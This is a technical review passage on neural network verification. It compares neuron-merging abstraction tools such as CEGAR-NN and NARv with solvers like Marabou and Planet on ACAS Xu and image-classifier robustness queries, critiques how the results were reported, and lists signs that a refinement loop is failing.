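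Ostrovsky and colleagues compared CNN-ABS with plain Marabou on three digit classifiers with 2,719 to 4,636 neurons. They ran 900 robustness queries with a one-hour limit. CNN-ABS solved 1.13 times as many queries as Marabou. On the queries both solved, its average time was 15.7% lower and its median 24.6% lower.

The gains came mainly from UNSAT queries, including 61 that Marabou alone could not finish. CNN-ABS solved most of these on small networks after few refinements. On SAT queries the two tools took about the same time, and CNN-ABS often had to restore the entire network. Ostrovsky and colleagues concluded that gradual refinement is ineffective.

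## When the method pays: measured speed, size and failures

Merging saves time if the solver calls on abstract networks take less time in total than one call on the original network. The most direct test is to run the same solver with and without merging, as Elboher and colleagues did in 2020 with CEGAR-NN and plain Marabou. Their results differed sharply between safety and robustness queries.

### CEGAR-NN against Marabou alone

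Both tools had 20 hours for each query, and CEGAR-NN merged to saturation. The safety queries covered two properties on each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks. The robustness queries were the 900 described earlier, with δ = 0.1 and a single competing advisory.

| | 90 safety queries | 900 robustness queries |
|---|---|---|
| Solved by CEGAR-NN | 58 | 805 |
| Solved by Marabou alone | 35 | 893 |
| Median time, CEGAR-NN | 1,045 seconds | 0.026 seconds |
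| Median time, Marabou alone | 63,671 seconds | 15.07 seconds |
| Average size of CEGAR-NN's final network | 385 nodes | 104.4 nodes |

The medians cover only queries that both tools solved, and the sizes include inputs and outputs, which make 310 nodes for an original network.

Merging clearly helped on the safety queries, where CEGAR-NN solved at least 23 queries that Marabou could not finish. Marabou's median time on the shared queries was 17.7 hours, close to the time limit, while CEGAR-NN's was about 17 minutes. The final networks were larger than the originals on average, but Elboher and colleagues suggest they were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged.

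Zhao and colleagues later found that Marabou gave wrong UNSAT answers on similar queries. Elboher and colleagues don't describe a check for such errors, so some of their 58 answers may lack a valid proof.

The published times also appear to cover only the solver's work, not the time spent building the abstract networks. The omission hardly matters for a query that takes 17 minutes, but when a query takes 0.026 seconds, preparing and merging the network could easily take longer than solving the query.

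### What the median leaves out

On the robustness queries, Marabou solved all 805 queries that CEGAR-NN solved and 88 more. The median doesn't reflect this difference because it leaves out those 88 queries, on which CEGAR-NN ran for 20 hours without an answer.

Those 88 runs total 1,760 hours. Saving 15 seconds on each of the other 805 queries would save less than three and a half hours in all. The actual saving may have been much larger, since Marabou could have taken hours on some of those queries, but Elboher and colleagues don't give the mean times that would show this.

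Including timeouts in the median would not show how common they are. With 900 queries, a tool can time out on 449 and still have a median well below the limit. Two better measures are the number of queries solved within each time limit and the mean time with every timeout counted as the full limit.

The same figures suggest that a user could combine the tools by running CEGAR-NN for one minute and then starting Marabou on the original network. This would take at most a minute longer than Marabou alone on any query and would settle at least 400 of the 900 robustness queries almost immediately.

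It is also unclear how many of CEGAR-NN's fast answers were proofs. Elboher and colleagues expected most of the robustness queries to be UNSAT, and they took the small final networks as evidence that many neurons are unnecessary for verification. But Zhao and colleagues found that almost all of the 900 robustness queries they ran are SAT. If these were the same queries, most of CEGAR-NN's fast answers were counterexamples. In those cases, the solver found an input that violated the limit in both a tiny network and the original. An attack on the original network can often find such an input just as quickly. Finding a counterexample with a network of 104 nodes also doesn't show that a proof could do without the other neurons.

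### NARv on image classifiers

Liu and colleagues tested NARv with two complete solvers, Marabou and Planet, and ran each solver alone for comparison. One network classifies handwritten digits and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The other classifies small colour images and has six hidden layers of 100 neurons. For each value of δ, they ran 25 queries on the first network and 12 on the second, with a limit of 10 hours (36,000 seconds) per query. The table gives the average time in seconds, followed by the number of queries solved.

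| Network | δ | NARv with Marabou | Marabou alone | NARv with Planet | Planet alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.02 | 100 (25) | 60 (25) | 119 (25) | 366 (25) |
| Digits | 0.03 | 972 (25) | 7,085 (22) | 260 (25) | 1,182 (25) |
| Digits | 0.04 | 2,458 (25) | 17,063 (15) | 454 (25) | 1,143 (25) |
| Digits | 0.05 | 8,057 (20) | 28,465 (7) | 586 (25) | 1,276 (25) |
| Colour images | 0.001 | 1,582 (12) | 8,824 (12) | 12,682 (8) | 34,642 (1) |
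| Colour images | 0.002 | 12,545 (8) | 28,516 (4) | 19,097 (7) | 36,000 (0) |
| Colour images | 0.003 | 15,242 (7) | 36,000 (0) | 15,250 (3) | 36,000 (0) |
| Colour images | 0.004 | 15,201 (7) | 36,000 (0) | 21,187 (3) | 36,000 (0) |

These averages count each timeout as the full 10 hours, so they equal 36,000 seconds where a solver finished nothing. They therefore reflect failures, unlike the 2020 medians.

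With Planet, NARv solved only 3 of the 12 colour-image queries at δ = 0.003 and 3 of the 12 at δ = 0.004. Nine timeouts would bring each average time to at least 27,000 seconds, but the printed averages are 15,250 and 21,187 seconds. Either some runs failed before the time limit or the table contains an error.

Merging made Marabou slower in only one row, the digit queries at δ = 0.02. Marabou alone needed just a minute for these, and NARv added about 40 seconds. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not help on very easy queries and suggest trying a fast bound computation first. NARv helped as soon as the queries got harder for Marabou. At δ = 0.03 it was seven times as fast as Marabou alone, and at δ = 0.05 it solved 20 queries, compared with 7 for Marabou alone.

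The choice of solver mattered even more on the digit network. At δ = 0.05, adding NARv to Marabou made verification 3.5 times as fast, but switching to Planet without NARv made it 22 times as fast. Planet without NARv was also faster than Marabou with NARv at δ = 0.04. On the colour images, Marabou was the better solver with or without merging. A speedup over one solver may therefore disappear when compared with a solver that suits the network better.

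### NARv and CEGAR-NN on ACAS Xu

Liu and colleagues compared their tool with CEGAR-NN on 900 robustness queries at each of four values of δ, with a one-hour limit. Both tools used Marabou. Each cell gives the number of queries solved, the average time in seconds, and the average number of hidden neurons in the final networks. The original networks have 300 hidden neurons.

| δ | NARv | CEGAR-NN, indicator-guided | CEGAR-NN, saturation |
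|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 888; 50 s; 271 | 892; 629 s; 860 | 884; 1,373 s; 828 |
| 0.02 | 881; 88 s; 210 | 815; 1,185 s; 882 | 731; 1,980 s; 824 |
| 0.03 | 893; 105 s; 212 | 497; 2,331 s; 887 | 368; 2,836 s; 784 |
| 0.04 | 886; 169 s; 229 | 327; 2,742 s; 884 | 233; 3,035 s; 684 |

At δ = 0.01, all three versions solved nearly every query, and indicator-guided CEGAR-NN solved four more than NARv but took much longer. If timeouts count as a full hour here too, NARv's 12 timeouts account for 48 seconds of its 50-second average. Its other 888 queries then took less than 2 seconds each on average, compared with about 600 seconds for the queries that indicator-guided CEGAR-NN solved.

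As δ grew, CEGAR-NN solved fewer queries. At δ = 0.04, both versions failed on most of them, while NARv still solved about 98%. The average sizes include only solved queries, which may explain why saturation appears to need smaller networks as δ grows. The queries that would have needed the largest networks probably timed out and were left out of the average.

NARv differs from CEGAR-NN in its classes, use of constants and refinement rule. The experiment changed all three at once, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

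It also doesn't include a run of Marabou alone on these queries. In 2020, plain Marabou solved 893 of the 900 robustness queries at δ = 0.1, although it was allowed 20 times as long for each. NARv is clearly a better merging tool than CEGAR-NN, but the ACAS Xu results don't establish that it is better than not merging.

### Why the counts for CEGAR-NN disagree

Four papers report how many of 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries CEGAR-NN solved, and the figures range from 805 down to 233.

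| Source | Solved | Time limit | δ | Unwanted behaviour | First abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elboher and colleagues, original paper | 805 | 20 hours | 0.1 | The runner-up overtakes the winner | Saturation |
| Elboher and colleagues, residual reasoning | 784 | 2 hours | Probably 0.1 | Probably the same | Unspecified |
| Cohen and colleagues, CEGARETTE | 397 | 2 hours | Probably 0.1 | Probably the same | Unspecified |
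| Liu and colleagues, NARv | 233 | 1 hour | 0.04 | The advisory changes | Saturation |

The 784 is the 900 queries minus 116 timeouts. Cohen and colleagues say they took their 20 robustness properties from the original paper, and the residual reasoning paper also uses 20 for each network, so δ and the form of the query were probably the same in all three papers.

The shorter time limit, 2 hours instead of 20, can explain the drop from 805 answered queries to 784. A drop of only 21 fits the earlier pattern, in which CEGAR-NN usually either answered a query quickly or didn't answer it at all.

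The drop from 784 to 397 is much harder to explain. Both experiments allowed two hours, used one core of the same processor model and shared code for merging and splitting neurons. Possible causes include a different version of Marabou, different solver settings and a different rule for choosing merges and splits, but neither paper describes its baseline in enough detail to tell which applies.

Cohen and colleagues point out that a small change to a query can send a solver along a very different search path. This could greatly affect individual queries, but it should speed up some and slow down others, so it is unlikely to account for a loss of almost 400.

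Solver errors might have affected the number of queries solved. A wrong UNSAT answer ends the loop and counts as a solved query, so a version of Marabou with fewer errors could appear to solve fewer queries. Comparing the recorded answers query by query would show whether this happened.

The gap between 805 and 233 has several possible causes, since the time limit, δ and the form of the query all differ. In Liu and colleagues' test, saturation solved fewer and fewer queries as δ rose from 0.01 to 0.04, yet in 2020 it solved 805 at δ = 0.1. This makes sense if most of the queries at δ = 0.1 are SAT. Queries are hardest near the largest δ at which the network is still robust, because a very small box is easy to prove safe and a large one usually contains a violation that is easy to find. The sizes of the final networks also fit this explanation. They averaged 104.4 nodes in 2020 and 684 hidden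 neurons at δ = 0.04, as one would expect if a real counterexample usually ended the loop early in the 2020 test.

The baseline changes how large later improvements look. CEGARETTE solved 851 queries, 454 more than CEGAR-NN in the same paper but only 67 more than CEGAR-NN in the residual reasoning paper. Cohen and colleagues left out a comparison with plain Marabou because earlier work had shown that merging often improves on direct verification. But in that earlier work, Marabou solved more of these robustness queries alone than with merging. Marabou alone took a median of 15 seconds, so it would probably have timed out on few queries with a two-hour limit.

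### How current verifiers handle these benchmarks

The solvers in these comparisons are no longer a strong baseline. In the 2026 verification competition, Ladner and colleagues allowed 116 seconds for each of the 186 ACAS Xu instances. Three of the 13 tools solved every instance, each proving 139 properties and finding 47 counterexamples.

The competition also has a harder fully connected benchmark called "cora", with 180 robustness queries on networks with seven layers of 250 neurons. Its total budget works out at 30 seconds per query. The table shows the results of selected tools:

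| Tool | ACAS Xu, of 186 | "cora", of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 152 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 152 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 150 |
| CORA | 184 | 140 |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 151 |
| nnenum | 183 | 22 |
| SuperSimple | 92 | 147 |

The ACAS Xu instances use the original list of ten properties, from which Elboher and colleagues also took their safety properties. In 2020, CEGAR-NN left 32 of 90 safety queries unsolved after 20 hours, about 620 times the competition's time limit. Part of the difference is due to hardware, since most of the leading tools ran on a graphics processor. But nnenum used only 64 virtual CPUs and still solved 183 instances, with one wrong answer.

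SuperSimple settles many queries without any search. It attacks the network to look for a counterexample, then tries two bound computations, the second an optimised version of the first, and stops if none of these settles the query. These steps settled half of the ACAS Xu instances and 147 of the 180 "cora" queries, 126 of them by finding a counterexample. Tests of a merging tool should therefore use the queries that remain after these simple steps.

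None of the 13 entrants' descriptions mentions merging neurons. Several use "abstraction" to mean enclosing the neurons' possible values in simple shapes, which leaves the network unchanged. CORA's team includes Ladner and Althoff, who developed the method of deleting neurons based on their bounds, but their entry's description doesn't mention that method either.

The evaluations of CEGAR-NN, AR⁴, CEGARETTE and NARv all used Marabou or Planet. Liu and colleagues left using faster, bound-based verifiers in their loop to future work. The speedups may not carry over to such verifiers, because merging can destroy the tight bounds they depend on. For example, R(x) + R(1 − x) is always 1 when x lies between 0 and 1. Both neurons are active throughout this range, so a verifier that tracks how they depend on x finds the exact value at once and can easily prove that the output stays below 1.5. Merging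 the neurons gives 2R(x + 1), which reaches 4, so this limit cannot be proved on the merged network.

ACAS Xu may also be a poor test of the method. The networks have only five inputs, so a verifier can divide the input box into smaller boxes until the bounds on each are tight enough, as PyRAT does on small problems. Such a verifier makes few or no case splits on neurons, so removing neurons saves it much less work. Dividing the input box is far less practical for an image with 784 pixels, so the "cora" queries that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck left unsolved (28 each) would be a more useful test.

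Another candidate is the Relusplitter benchmark, which does roughly the opposite of merging. Its developers take a network and a property from an earlier competition and build an equivalent network on which the property is harder to verify, by replacing neurons whose state is fixed with neurons that may be active or inactive. Some of the starting networks come from ACAS Xu. The added neurons are redundant by design, so a good merging tool should be able to remove many of them. CEGAR-NN's preparation also builds a larger equivalent network, but the copies it makes of a neuron have the same range as the original, so they don't create new uncertainty in this way.

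### Signs that the loop is failing

The published measurements don't give a precise threshold for when to give up on merging and verify the original network directly, but the refinement loop produces enough information for a user to spot trouble early.

When CEGAR-NN succeeded on Zhao and colleagues' safety queries, it needed about two solver calls on average. A run still producing spurious counterexamples after ten calls is already far above that average. Some tools make many splits between calls, so it helps to count both. For example, a tool must make at least 660 splits to get from a saturated ACAS Xu network to one with 684 hidden neurons.

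**Growing networks.** Total size can be a misleading measure of difficulty, as the successful safety runs with 385 nodes show. The number of neurons whose state the bounds leave open is a better measure, because these neurons may need a case split. For example, if bounds fix 200 of the original network's 300 neurons, 100 remain open. An abstract network with 150 neurons, 130 of them open, is smaller but may well be harder to verify. The time per solver call is also useful. If calls keep getting longer and the counterexamples are still spurious, refinement will probably lead to a query as hard as the original one.

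If the solver keeps returning the same spurious input, or inputs close to it, the splits aren't removing the error that produces them. The tool can track how far the abstract output exceeds the limit at each counterexample. With a limit of 10 and successive outputs of 40, 39 and 38, the loop would need about 28 more rounds at the same rate to reach the limit. A sensible response is to split several neurons at once or change the rule for choosing them.

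Some failures can be detected before the solver runs. If a lower bound on the abstract network's output is above the limit, every allowed input is a counterexample and the solver cannot return UNSAT. In Cohen and colleagues' small example, a simple bound computation would have shown that the first solver call was pointless. A similar check is to evaluate both networks at a few hundred random inputs. If most inputs violate the limit in the abstract network but none do in the original, the abstract network is too coarse.

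The safest arrangement, which doesn't require recognising any of these signs, is to run the loop and a direct verification of the original network side by side, with equal shares of the computer's time, and stop as soon as either finishes. This takes at most about twice as long as the faster of the two would take alone. On the 2020 queries, with enough extra time to make up for the sharing, it would have solved at least 58 of the safety queries and all 893 robustness queries that Marabou could solve.
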